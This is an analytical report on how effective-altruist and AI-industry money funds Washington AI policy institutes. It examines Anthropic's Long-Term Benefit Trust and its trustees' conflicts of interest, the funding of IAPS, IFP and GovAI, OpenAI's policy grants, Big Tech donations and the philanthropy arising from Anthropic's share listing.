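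Anthropic therefore created a special class of stock, Class T, and gave it to a trust. The stock carries no right to profits, but it lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors, at first one of five and later a majority, as time passed and the company raised money. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* set a four-year limit for reaching that majority. The company must also notify the trustees before it takes certain major steps.

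Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who designed the trust, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* how it ties the trustees to the company as well as separating them from it. Anthropic chose the first five trustees. The trustees, who serve one-year terms, have since elected their own successors, but they must consult the company's directors and chief executive about each one. They can ask for any information they reasonably need, though Anthropic can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

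Directors appointed by the trust became a majority of Anthropic's board in 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to what Anthropic then listed as a board of seven. That majority soon became less secure. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that by early October one of the trust's four seats was empty and the chief executive could break a tie. It also notes that the trust agreement is not public.

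The trust kept its right to choose most of Anthropic's board when the company went public. Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that a single new share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, would carry 50.1% of the votes on other matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees sided with them. A trustee therefore has real power over who runs Anthropic, unless the founders and staff unite against the trust.

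### Matheny left the trust and Fontaine stayed

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He left in December 2023. Anthropic said he wanted to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

Senator Cruz's letter of September 2024, which counted Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust among RAND's ties to AI companies, was therefore nine months out of date. The mistake is understandable, since Anthropic seems to have made no announcement when Matheny left, and people who followed the trust closely were still finding out in the spring of 2024. Cruz could have made a stronger point with the right dates, because Matheny was still a trustee when President Biden signed the executive order, and his resignation dealt only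 with conflicts in RAND's later work.

Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of CNAS, joined the trust in June 2025. He had worked at the State Department and the National Security Council and as a foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain, and Anthropic presented him as the trust's expert on national security. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) reported that he was still one of the trust's four trustees on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

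Trustees own no shares in Anthropic and get none of its profits. Anthropic said when announcing another appointment in 2026 that they are "compensated only for their time and service", but did not give an amount. The amount matters for judging the conflict because a fee comparable to a corporate director's might influence the head of an established institute, while a token fee hardly would.

The reason Anthropic gave for Matheny's departure applies to Fontaine too. Both men ran institutes that advise the government on AI while helping to oversee a company affected by that advice. If anything, the case for leaving has become stronger, since the trust had a say over only a small part of the board in 2023 and now chooses most of it. Fontaine could answer that RAND had just helped the White House with binding rules, while CNAS takes no positions as an institution, and that a trustee is supposed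 to restrain the company. Both points have some force, but CNAS's researchers do recommend policies under their own names, knowing that their chief executive helps oversee an AI company.

The seat gives Fontaine a say over Anthropic, but it gives the company no formal say over CNAS. Anthropic's influence over him is weaker and less direct. He needs a new term every year, and the trustees who grant it must consult the company about appointments.

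Fontaine's other post at Anthropic is harder to defend as a form of oversight. In August 2025 he became a founding member of its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, which the company set up to find valuable uses for its models in defence and intelligence and to deepen its partnerships with public bodies (Anthropic, 2025). He is therefore helping Anthropic win over government users while also checking that it behaves responsibly.

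The two posts became more awkward in 2026, when Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* that the Pentagon had blacklisted the company by August. The Pentagon's AI office had been among CNAS's largest donors in 2025. Anything CNAS published about the dispute would have concerned both a major donor and a company its chief executive helped to oversee.

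Anthropic publicly lists both of Fontaine's posts next to his job at CNAS. It is less clear how consistently CNAS tells readers about them when it writes about AI companies. Its public statement on independence does not commit it to doing so, though a sentence in each paper on the subject would be enough.

### Cuéllar and the trust's move away from effective altruism

A third think tank president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, served more briefly. A former justice of the California Supreme Court, he joined the trust in January 2026 while he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He also chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, which funds CNAS, CSIS and CSET. He had planned to leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford, according to Anthropic (2026). In early August, Anthropic announced that he had left the trust to become the company's first chief global affairs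 officer, in charge of its policy work and dealings with governments.

Of the three cases, Cuéllar's is the most troubling for the trust itself. Anthropic describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, but within about seven months he went from overseeing the company's managers to working for them. Nothing suggests that he did the job badly or had the new post in mind when he became a trustee. Still, a trustee who might later want a job at Anthropic has a reason to be agreeable, and the ban on owning shares doesn't remove that reason. For about six months, Carnegie's president also had a role at an AI company while Carnegie's scholars were writing about AI.

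Jacobin, a socialist magazine, sees Fontaine's seat as a sign of a growing union between Anthropic, effective altruism and the national security establishment. The list of trustees supports only part of this, because the establishment's share of seats has grown but the trust's formal ties to effective altruism have weakened. The first five trustees included Zachary Robinson, who later became chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. Christiano left in April 2024 for the government's AI Safety Institute, and Robinson left in January 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that by October the trustees were Fontaine, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat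 vacant. Mowshowitz, who worries about catastrophic risk himself, complains that the trust now looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety.

### The Wilson Center's AI training for congressional staff

The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars was an unusual host for a privately funded programme, because Congress created it in 1968 and paid for part of its budget. Its AI training for congressional staff depended on three grants from Open Philanthropy, of $400,000, $291,214 and $2,011,251, for a total of $2,702,465.

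This is less than a fifth of what CNAS received, but it paid for training congressional aides, which CNAS's grants did not. A course has an aide's attention for hours at a time, often before the aide has formed a view, while a think tank's report has to compete for it. Training also reaches many offices at once, whereas a Horizon fellow works in one. It has less influence on any particular bill, because aides go back to work for their own members and hear from lobbyists the same afternoon.

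When such a course has a single funder, it is important to examine what the course covers. A donor worried about catastrophe may pay for an ordinary introduction to machine learning, expecting that officials who understand the technology will come to take its dangers seriously, or may want the course to teach those dangers directly. The size of the grants doesn't show which happened here, so one would have to compare the reading lists and speakers with those of similar courses that other donors paid for.

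The programme ended because the government cut back the Wilson Center. On 14 March 2025 President Trump ordered the Center to shrink to the minimum that the law requires. Within three weeks its president, Mark Green, had resigned and most of its employees were on leave, which left nobody to run a training programme. The programme's private funder had tripled its support, though people usually see dependence on one private funder as riskier than dependence on government money.

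### CSIS, Carnegie, Brookings and the Federation of American Scientists

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is a large institute that does a good deal of AI work without Coefficient as a major donor. CSIS's *Our Donors* covers gifts of $5,000 or more in the year to September 2025, the same period as CNAS's list. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is among the foundations that CSIS's *Foundation and Nonprofit* lists as giving $250,000 or more. Any gift from Coefficient that year was therefore under $250,000, at most half the minimum for CNAS's top band. The Wadhwani Foundation is on the list, and CSIS's AI centre bears its name. CSIS and CNAS study many of the same subjects, including chips and competition with China, so an interest in them is poor evidence of EA funding.

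The clearest links at the Carnegie Endowment and the Brookings Institution are personal ties to Anthropic. Cuéllar was on Anthropic's trust for about his last six months at Carnegie. Bernanke, who joined the trust in July 2026, is a distinguished fellow at Brookings. He is an economist and doesn't run the institute, so his position creates much less of a conflict than Fontaine's. Neither man's seat on the trust shows whether his institute takes Coefficient's money for AI work, or how much.

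The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which atomic scientists founded in 1945, received $544,000 in EA-linked money through an intermediary, the Horizon Institute. FAS also runs a fellowship for people who want to develop AI safety policy. It chose the 2026 fellows from 3,700 applicants, according to its announcement, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The Horizon grant doesn't show who pays for this fellowship. The number of applicants suggests that interest in such work now extends well beyond the few thousand people who might attend an effective altruism conference.

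## Newer institutes: IAPS, the Institute for Progress and GovAI

CNAS could carry on without Coefficient Giving's money, but some younger institutes would probably have to shrink or close. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) grew out of an EA research group and appears to get most of its income from Coefficient. The Institute for Progress (IFP) works on a wider range of issues and doesn't present itself as an EA body, but its co-founder now runs Coefficient's work on US AI policy. GovAI, which worked mainly from Britain until recently, has received several million dollars from Coefficient. In 2024 Senator Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether GovAI had broken the law on foreign agents.

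### IAPS and its parent organisation

Peter Wildeford, a data scientist and professional forecaster, co-founded both IAPS and its parent, Rethink Priorities, according to IAPS's *Peter Wildeford*. Rethink Priorities, founded in 2018, studies how to do the most good with limited money and has teams on animal welfare, global health and moral philosophy. Its AI governance team began publishing as IAPS in September 2023. IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* describes the institute's mission as reducing the risks of advanced AI. The institute planned long research projects and quick briefings for decision-makers, and said that some of its work would not be public.

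Legally, IAPS has been a project of Rethink Priorities, its fiscal sponsor, meaning a registered charity that lends its tax status and back office to a group that has neither. IAPS describes itself as accountable to Rethink Priorities' board. Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) explains that a sponsor with what accountants call variance power owns the project's money and makes the final decision on how to spend it. In late 2025, Rethink Priorities was preparing to make IAPS independent, but IAPS's website still named Rethink Priorities as its sponsor in 2026.

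In 2024 Rethink Priorities sponsored or incubated not only IAPS but also Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the Insect Institute, whose staff talked to the British government about animal disease rules. Its board was therefore responsible for work that included memos to the US Senate about AI and advice on insects.

IAPS has since hired people with more conventional Washington careers. Leigh Nolan, its policy director, spent 14 years in national security posts in the US government, according to IAPS's *Leigh Nolan Appointed as Policy Director*. Wildeford is now chief strategy officer, and Jenny Marron is executive director. CSET started with a similar mix, but its funder could assess the staff before giving any money, whereas IAPS hired many of its staff after it was funded.

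### IAPS's dependence on one funder

Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) confirms that Open Philanthropy recommended $11,510,081 in general support for IAPS over two years in April 2025. Open Philanthropy had earlier given IAPS $2,916,898 for salaries and other running costs, apparently in January 2024. It added $828,049 in April 2024 (Open Philanthropy, 2024). The table also shows grants to GovAI, with figures from Open Philanthropy's list of grants and from Longterm Wiki's *GovAI*, which copies the funder's description.

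| Recipient | Award date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | January 2024 (apparently) | $2,916,898 | Salaries and running costs |
| IAPS | April 2024 | $828,049 | Salaries and running costs |
| IAPS | April 2025 | $11,510,081 | General support for two years |
| **IAPS total** | | **$15,255,028** | |
| GovAI | 2024 | $2,500,000 | General support |
| GovAI | February 2025 | $2,995,207 | General support, in two grants |
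| **GovAI total** | | **$5,495,207** | |

Outsiders can only estimate Open Philanthropy's share of IAPS's income, because Rethink Priorities publishes one set of accounts for everything it does. The 2025 grant averages $5.76 million a year. Open Philanthropy's share would fall below half only if other donors gave IAPS more than that every year, which is nearly a third of the $18 million that all donors gave to all of Rethink Priorities' programmes and projects in 2024. There is no sign that IAPS has other donors on that scale. If the others gave $1 million a year, Open Philanthropy's share would be about 85%, and if they gave $2 million it would be about 74%. Three-quarters or more seems a fair guess. That is close to CSET's position in its early years and far above the tenth to a quarter of its income that CNAS probably gets from Open Philanthropy.

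According to its accounts, Rethink Priorities held $1,504,359 at the end of 2024 that donors had reserved for AI governance and strategy. If IAPS was spending roughly what Open Philanthropy had given it that year, this reserve would have lasted about five months without new funding. The next grant came in the fourth month. Rethink Priorities might have helped from its $4.7 million in unrestricted funds, but those had to cover its other programmes too.

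General support lets IAPS direct its own work, but the grant runs out around April 2027 and IAPS needs it renewed. IAPS hired ten people in 2025, so a refusal would do more damage now than two years earlier, and its managers know this without Coefficient having to mention it. The need for renewal probably puts more pressure on IAPS's broad subject than on any particular finding. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", so IAPS could hardly expect a renewal if it lost interest in those risks, but it might well get one after publishing an unwelcome paper about chips.

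IAPS doesn't accept money from for-profit organisations. This has an obvious advantage for an institute that writes about chip smuggling, since it means taking no money from Nvidia. But the rule also excludes the companies whose gifts help CNAS diversify its funding. That leaves IAPS with foundations and individuals, and Coefficient is by far the largest of these donors in the field, so the rule makes it harder for IAPS to reduce its dependence on Coefficient. Rethink Priorities does little to offset that dependence, since it also does research for Coefficient on global health.

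### What IAPS proposes and what it claims

IAPS published eight major reports in 2025, several of them about keeping advanced AI from people who would misuse it. One proposed "differential access", giving defenders of computer systems better or earlier access to AI hacking tools than attackers get. Another examined chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and when companies would need to coordinate to keep that reasoning readable. A third outlined a reserve of AI experts whom the government could call on in a crisis. In May 2026, while the White House was considering executive action, *After Mythos* (O'Brien, 2026) proposed responses to the national security risks of the most advanced models.

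The clearest claims of influence are about chips. IAPS (2025) reported that two bills in Congress incorporated its research. The Chip Security Act drew on its work on location verification, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act on its proposal for a whistleblower programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. IAPS also said its recommendations were "reflected" in the parts of President Trump's AI Action Plan on location verification and research priorities.

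Location verification lets an exporter or a regulator check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. In one common design, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key that is hard to extract from the hardware. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message and the reply take 10 milliseconds together, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. That is precise enough to confirm, using a server in Singapore, that a chip sold to a data centre in Malaysia had not gone to China. Slow connections weaken the test because they can make a nearby chip look far away, and an honest owner would then have to explain the delay.

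Charities must describe their lobbying to the tax authorities under penalty of perjury, so Rethink Priorities' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, is better evidence than the institute's own review. In it, the charity reported that IAPS staff had given Senate aides private comments on legislation, taken part in meetings about a hearing on chip smuggling, and presented a memo on "CDDC" at Federation of American Scientists events on Capitol Hill. "CDDC" almost certainly stands for coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, a scheme for developers to warn the government when a new model turns out to be dangerous.

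So IAPS was in touch with the Senate about smuggling before the 2025 bills, which makes its claim to have contributed believable. It's less clear how much difference IAPS made. Rethink Priorities didn't name the legislation its staff commented on, and senators who worry about China had their own reasons to want smuggling stopped. The word "incorporate" also allows for a good deal of borrowing from others. IAPS was one of many groups that sent the administration recommendations for the AI Action Plan, so a match between a recommendation and the plan is even weaker evidence of influence.

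Rethink Priorities put its lobbying costs at $45,049, about 0.2% of its spending. That sum covers all of its projects, including Apollo Research's meetings in Europe and Singapore. The figure is small partly because the tax rules count only attempts to influence legislation. A briefing on how smugglers work doesn't clearly count, though it costs an institute about as much to prepare as a briefing on how to vote, which does.

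IAPS has received Open Philanthropy money, directly or through its parent, since it was founded, so there is no earlier record to compare its views with. Its tone has followed the political mood in Washington more closely than one might expect from a group founded to reduce AI risk. In her review of 2025, Marron noted that policy had moved towards innovation and infrastructure, and wrote of AI's growing abilities that "we want this growth to continue". PauseAI US, by contrast, calls for a halt. Marron's sentence may reflect tact towards the Trump administration or her own view, but either way it seems unlikely that she wrote it to please a donor worried about AI.

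### The Institute for Progress and Caleb Watney

IFP is harder to classify. Caleb Watney co-founded it in 2022 to speed up scientific, technological and industrial progress. As co-chief executive he managed its work on AI, skilled immigration and metascience, the study of how to fund and organise research. People can support this programme without fearing an AI catastrophe, and much of it would appeal to those who find effective altruists too gloomy about technology. Watney also began his career outside effective altruism, working at the Mercatus Center and the R Street Institute, which both favour free markets, and at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to moderate Democrats.

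His move to Coefficient made the link much closer. He became its first managing director of public policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (9 July 2026). He oversees Coefficient's US AI policy work, government relations and Abundance & Growth Fund, whose director, Matt Clancy, is another former IFP colleague. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the US AI policy grants until then, helped recruit him and now focuses on AI governance and policy abroad.

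Watney moved to Coefficient from the top job at a think tank it had supported since the think tank's early days, and he now has a large say in which institutes get money. People who worry about Coefficient's influence usually picture the reverse, with its staff and ideas moving into think tanks. Watney intends to use his position to build new institutes. He said that AI would require wise and capable institutions, "many of which don't exist yet", and that philanthropy had a critical role in cultivating them. He also wants to include people who will argue about the trade-offs, which suggests he isn't looking for institutes that all agree.

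Watney built IFP, worked with its staff for years and has a reputation tied to its success, so grants to it involve a clear conflict of interest. Coefficient did not say in its announcement who will decide on such grants. It did say that Muehlhauser's team may still make some grants for US AI policy, so Muehlhauser could handle IFP's, but Coefficient hopes that Watney will eventually take over all of that work. The conflict is harder to avoid in grants from the Abundance & Growth Fund. Clancy also comes from IFP, so keeping both of them out of a decision would mean giving it to someone above Watney or outside the fund.

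A recusal would also not cover grants to IFP's competitors. IAPS and IFP both want to influence AI policy in Washington, and they recruit from much the same pool. When IAPS's grant ends in 2027, the decision on renewing it will probably fall to Watney or someone who reports to him. He may well be a very good judge of IAPS, since few people know better how to get an idea from a paper into a bill. Any foundation that hires grantmakers from the field it funds has this difficulty, though few supply as much of a field's money as Coefficient does.

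When Coefficient announced that it had hired the co-founder who ran IFP to lead its US policy work, it credited IFP with "an incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact". Effective altruists use "counterfactual" for changes that would not have happened otherwise, so this is a much stronger claim than IAPS's statement that two bills drew on its research. Coefficient did not name a law or regulation in the announcement to support it. The praise also deserves less weight because Coefficient was an early funder of IFP and was announcing its own hire. The hire is better evidence that Coefficient believes the claim, since it probably would not have put him in charge of US policy if it thought IFP had achieved little.

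### GovAI's move to Washington

GovAI traces its founding to Yale in 2016 and then spent several years at Oxford, which is why people often call it an Oxford institute. It is now an American nonprofit with a British subsidiary and offices in London and Washington. GovAI announced the permanent Washington office on 13 November 2026 and plans to expand its US policy team from five people to dozens (GovAI 2026).

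GovAI had already been looking for someone to lead the expansion. *Head of US Policy*, a job advertisement from earlier in 2026, listed six US researchers, offered $170,000 to $205,000 a year, and described the lack of a dedicated leader as the largest constraint on the plan. Money could become another constraint. If a researcher costs about $250,000 a year with benefits and office space, a team of 30 would cost $7.5 million a year, more than the two GovAI awards in the table combined. Other donors could cover some of that, but GovAI would probably have to ask Coefficient for a good deal more.

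The advertisement asked for someone who would act as an "honest broker" for policymakers, answering their questions and leaving the conclusions open. Some of the team's analysis is private because officials and others request it for their own use. This is a reasonable way to be useful, but critics can't check private memos for bias, just as they couldn't check RAND's advice to the White House in 2023.

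GovAI's recent papers for an American audience mostly cover subjects that would interest any administration. Its researchers have written about how easily American workers could adapt to losing their jobs to AI, whether the United Arab Emirates has an advantage in building data centres, and what slows the US military's adoption of AI. The paper closest to the funder's concern with catastrophe is about whether AI could enable a cyberattack on the US power grid.

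GovAI may have more influence through the people it trains. Its three-month, full-time programme, meant to speed up fellows' careers in AI policy, had thirteen fellows in autumn 2025 and seventeen in summer 2026. A separate part-time course serves people who already work in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. Three groups have completed it, and a fourth was due to finish in December 2026. Outsiders would need to see the reading lists to judge this course, as with the Wilson Center's former course for congressional staff. The lists matter all the more because GovAI also produces analysis for officials.

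GovAI's full-time fellowships attract nearly 20,000 applications a year for somewhat more than 100 places, and IAPS chose 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants in 2025. Both accept roughly one application in 200. Because so many people want to enter the field, the number who get in depends largely on how many places donors will pay for, and the institutes have great freedom in choosing whom to take.

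GovAI makes modest claims about its influence on policy. It cites comments it sent to federal agencies as early as 2022, including on NIST's framework for managing AI risk, and some of the earliest research on compute governance, the use of computing power as a point of control over AI. It says its work has informed consequential decisions but doesn't name them. The most specific account of its influence is an accusation by Senator Cruz.

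### Cruz's request to the Justice Department

In November 2024 Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about foreign influence on American AI policy, asking the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations had failed to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). FARA covers people who act politically in the US for a foreign principal. His main example was GovAI, then generally known as the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*.

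Cruz argued that GovAI was foreign and that it was politically active in the US. It was organised and mostly operated in Britain, and he called its US branch "merely a shell subsidiary" with a virtual office. Most of its directors and officers were foreign citizens, and its director, Ben Garfinkel, lived in Britain. In the US, GovAI had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and joined the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, and its staff had lobbied policymakers in person. Cruz also thought that it had helped to shape NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, which cited GovAI several times.

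Much of this was probably accurate. GovAI says that it had no permanent staff presence in Washington until recently, and the citations suggest that NIST's drafters had read its work. But these two points don't establish a duty to register. FARA applies to agents, who must be acting for a foreign principal. Cruz's letter described GovAI as a foreign principal and concluded that it should register, but on that reading the duty would fall on whoever represented GovAI in the US. If GovAI was the agent, Cruz needed to show that a foreign principal had directed it or paid for most of its work.

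The British government was the best candidate for a foreign state directing GovAI. GovAI was about to hold an invitation-only conference in San Francisco with the UK's AI Safety Institute, and the two had research collaborations. This was a real tie to a foreign state, and an investigator could reasonably have asked who set the agenda, but holding a conference together is not the same as taking orders. GovAI's funding fits the theory less well, since Open Philanthropy, an American funder, gave it $2.5 million in 2024.

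He also portrayed GovAI as promoting left-wing social policy because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. Two years later, GovAI was publishing on American jobs and military adoption of AI, and concern about AI's effect on employment had spread well beyond the left.

Garland had about two months left in office when the letter arrived. Whatever the department did with it, GovAI has since opened an office in Washington, hired there and made further growth in the city one of its central goals. Much of the original complaint no longer applies, because the American nonprofit is now the parent and the British company the subsidiary. GovAI may have made that change for practical reasons, such as tax deductions for American donors, and not because of Cruz. His complaint could still apply if a foreign government paid for work in the Washington office, but none of his evidence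 showed that.

### How the advocacy groups compare

The advocacy groups that arrived in Washington in 2023 were more open about wanting power. That October, Matsakis found that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was advertising for staff to help it "become one of the major players influencing AI policy". The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) relied mainly on opinion polls, and Axios, Vox and other outlets reported on its work within two months of its launch. A poll can show a senator that voters are worried, which may matter more in an election year than a careful paper on chip tracking. A poll is also easier to bias, since the wording of a question can change the answer.

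The difference in lobbying between these advocacy groups and the institutes is mostly one of proportion. The Center for AI Safety had registered a lobbyist by October 2023, and IAPS was commenting privately on Senate legislation the following year. An advocacy group can put its main effort into getting a bill passed, while lobbying accounted for a tiny part of Rethink Priorities' costs.

Matsakis saw AIPI and IAPS as part of the same intellectual tradition, whose main concern is AI displacing humans as the most powerful beings on the planet. She thought lawmakers should also listen to people outside that tradition. The groups differed more in their funding than in their ideas. Eric Gastfriend was paying for ARI himself, so it could start without Open Philanthropy's approval, which IAPS has never been in a position to do.

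## Think tank money from AI companies and AI fortunes

CNAS's donors in the year to September 2025 included Google, Nvidia and Coefficient Giving. Companies that make AI models and chips also pay for some of what Washington think tanks write about AI, so it makes little sense to judge EA-linked funding without looking at theirs. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 has made the comparison harder, because some of the people it made rich have ties to effective altruism and plan to give shares away, and Anthropic will contribute more shares itself.

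### OpenAI's grants of August 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy ideas for an economy with advanced AI. The paper offered outsiders funding to work on these ideas, including research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. Applications were open from 12 May to 28 June, according to Granted AI, a directory of grants. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants*, an organisation could apply only once and had to identify which of OpenAI's proposals its project would "develop, evaluate, or challenge".

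More than 400 people and organisations applied, and OpenAI chose 14 projects, which it announced on 17 August in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The projects share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, plus the credits. The work lasts six months, with results due in 2027. Half of the recipients are American policy organisations, and the rest include European think tanks, a Brazilian hospital and universities in Singapore and South Korea.

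| American recipient | Project |
|---|---|
| American Enterprise Institute (AEI) | Scenarios for AI's effect on jobs, with a policy response for each |
| Progressive Policy Institute | Benefits that follow workers from job to job, and insurance against the decline of an occupation |
| Tax Foundation | Tax options if AI shifts income from wages to profits |
| Abundance Institute | How states can expand electricity supply to meet demand from data centres |
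| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Sharing information across borders about AI and biological risks |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Warning signs and responses for AI systems that improve themselves without control |
| Council on Strategic Risks | AI safety training for national security professionals, including contact with AI companies |

*OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) points out that the winners of OpenAI's funding come from across the political spectrum, and that the conservative AEI will share its project with the liberal Urban Institute. OpenAI also invited applicants to challenge its assumptions, but it had more control over the questions than over the answers. Most of the economic projects assume rapid progress in AI and ask how to spread the gains or soften the losses. None is mainly about licensing AI companies, making them liable for harm or protecting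 copyright, all of which could cost OpenAI a great deal. The project on self-improving systems comes closest to addressing limits, because it is meant to produce criteria for when a warning sign should lead companies and governments to act.

The Abundance Institute's project fits OpenAI's commercial interests best. OpenAI needs electricity for data centres, and the institute will write a framework for states that want to supply more of it. The Tax Foundation's project could work against those interests, since the foundation may well recommend taxing companies like OpenAI in its paper on replacing lost wage taxes.

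OpenAI's announcement doesn't give amounts for individual grants. It describes many of the planned reports as public, but doesn't specify whether a grantee must show OpenAI a draft, or whether OpenAI can delay or veto publication. Those terms would matter more than the amounts, which are small. Coefficient's current grant to IAPS averages $5.76 million a year, nearly six times the cash for all 14 OpenAI projects. Losing $71,000, the average per project, would hardly affect AEI. OpenAI has bought attention to its chosen subjects for fairly little money, but it has not made any large institute dependent on it.

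### Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia

Every year, Google publishes a list of the trade associations, independent groups and other tax-exempt bodies that get the largest contributions from its US policy team. The 2025 list includes the Abundance Institute, the AI Infrastructure Coalition and Georgetown University. The Abundance Institute, which supports lighter AI regulation, has received support from at least two companies that would benefit from lighter AI regulation, Google and OpenAI.

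The list has names but no amounts, and it covers only the policy team. Its entry for Georgetown could refer to CSET or to another programme at the university, and the list may not include the gift to CSET from Google's charitable arm.

Mother Jones' *Google Has Made Some Generous Contributions to Climate Change Deniers* (2019) carried a Guardian investigation of groups that opposed action on climate change and appeared on an earlier list of organizations Google had funded. Google declined to tell The Guardian how much it had given them. The list also included the Center for American Progress, a progressive institute, so being on it was poor evidence that Google shared a group's views. A company may support an institute for its work on competition law and, in doing so, help fund its work on climate or AI.

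Outsiders also can't reliably use the list to follow changes. Google removed more than 200 groups in early 2025, and the largest category of removals was related to diversity and inclusion, but Campaign for Accountability's *Google’s Disappearing DEI Groups* (2025) could not establish whether Google had stopped funding them. The watchdog's research arm, the Tech Transparency Project, built a public database of groups funded by Google, Facebook and Amazon, which it describes in *Working the Refs*. Google has stated clearer terms for academics. In *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research*, the company said that it requires researchers to disclose its money and pays for separate pieces of research without trying to shape what they write later. Think tanks may not get the same terms.

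The recipients' own donor lists give a better idea of how much Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia gave. According to CNAS's donation bands, those three and Google together gave it between $300,000 and $700,000 in the year to September 2025, less than half of what Coefficient's grants average. Amazon's gift has no stated upper limit and might change that comparison. Nvidia gave CSET less than it gave CNAS. At both institutes, most of the known company gifts are small compared with what Coefficient has paid.

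Companies spend far more on lobbying and elections than on think tanks. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Election spending is even larger. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, their leaders and investors gave over $180 million before the 2026 midterms to super PACs, which may spend without limit on elections, and to groups that don't name their donors.

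These donors fund opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards.

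Investors' gifts to think tanks are the hardest to find. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz appear in the election figures because campaign law requires super PACs to report their donors. No similar law requires investors to report gifts to think tanks, so outsiders learn of these gifts only if the think tank names its donors.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 on 18 November 2026. The money it has set aside for giving comes from three sources, which *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes in detail.

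The largest is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic gave it 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company's stock, and the board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits, but none of its Anthropic shares will pay for lobbying or political giving. It could still fund think tanks, because a grant to study AI rules is normally neither lobbying nor political giving. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so any such grant would be company money.

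Gifts from employees are harder to classify. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share donation programme. The company adds one share for each share pledged by newer employees and three for each pledged by longer-serving ones. If an early employee with ties to effective altruism gives a policy institute one share, the institute can end up with four, three of them from Anthropic. The donation could accurately be called either an EA gift or a company gift. Canelakes cites an estimate from TechCrunch that employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would bring in roughly $53 billion in matching shares. Anthropic would therefore supply about 70% of the total.

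Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the matching shares are Class N stock. Anthropic told investors that these shares carry no votes on ordinary matters, so a charity that keeps them gains when the price rises but gets no say in how Anthropic behaves.

The third source is Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company told investors that these pledges were "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A founder could legally give less, give later or give to something else.

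The unnamed nonprofit that received Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake could also support policy institutes. Shultz (2026) notes in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are reportedly among Anthropic's largest investors. Google thus owns part of a competitor and funds several of the institutes that write about both companies. Its financial interest in Anthropic is more direct than any now on record for Moskovitz.

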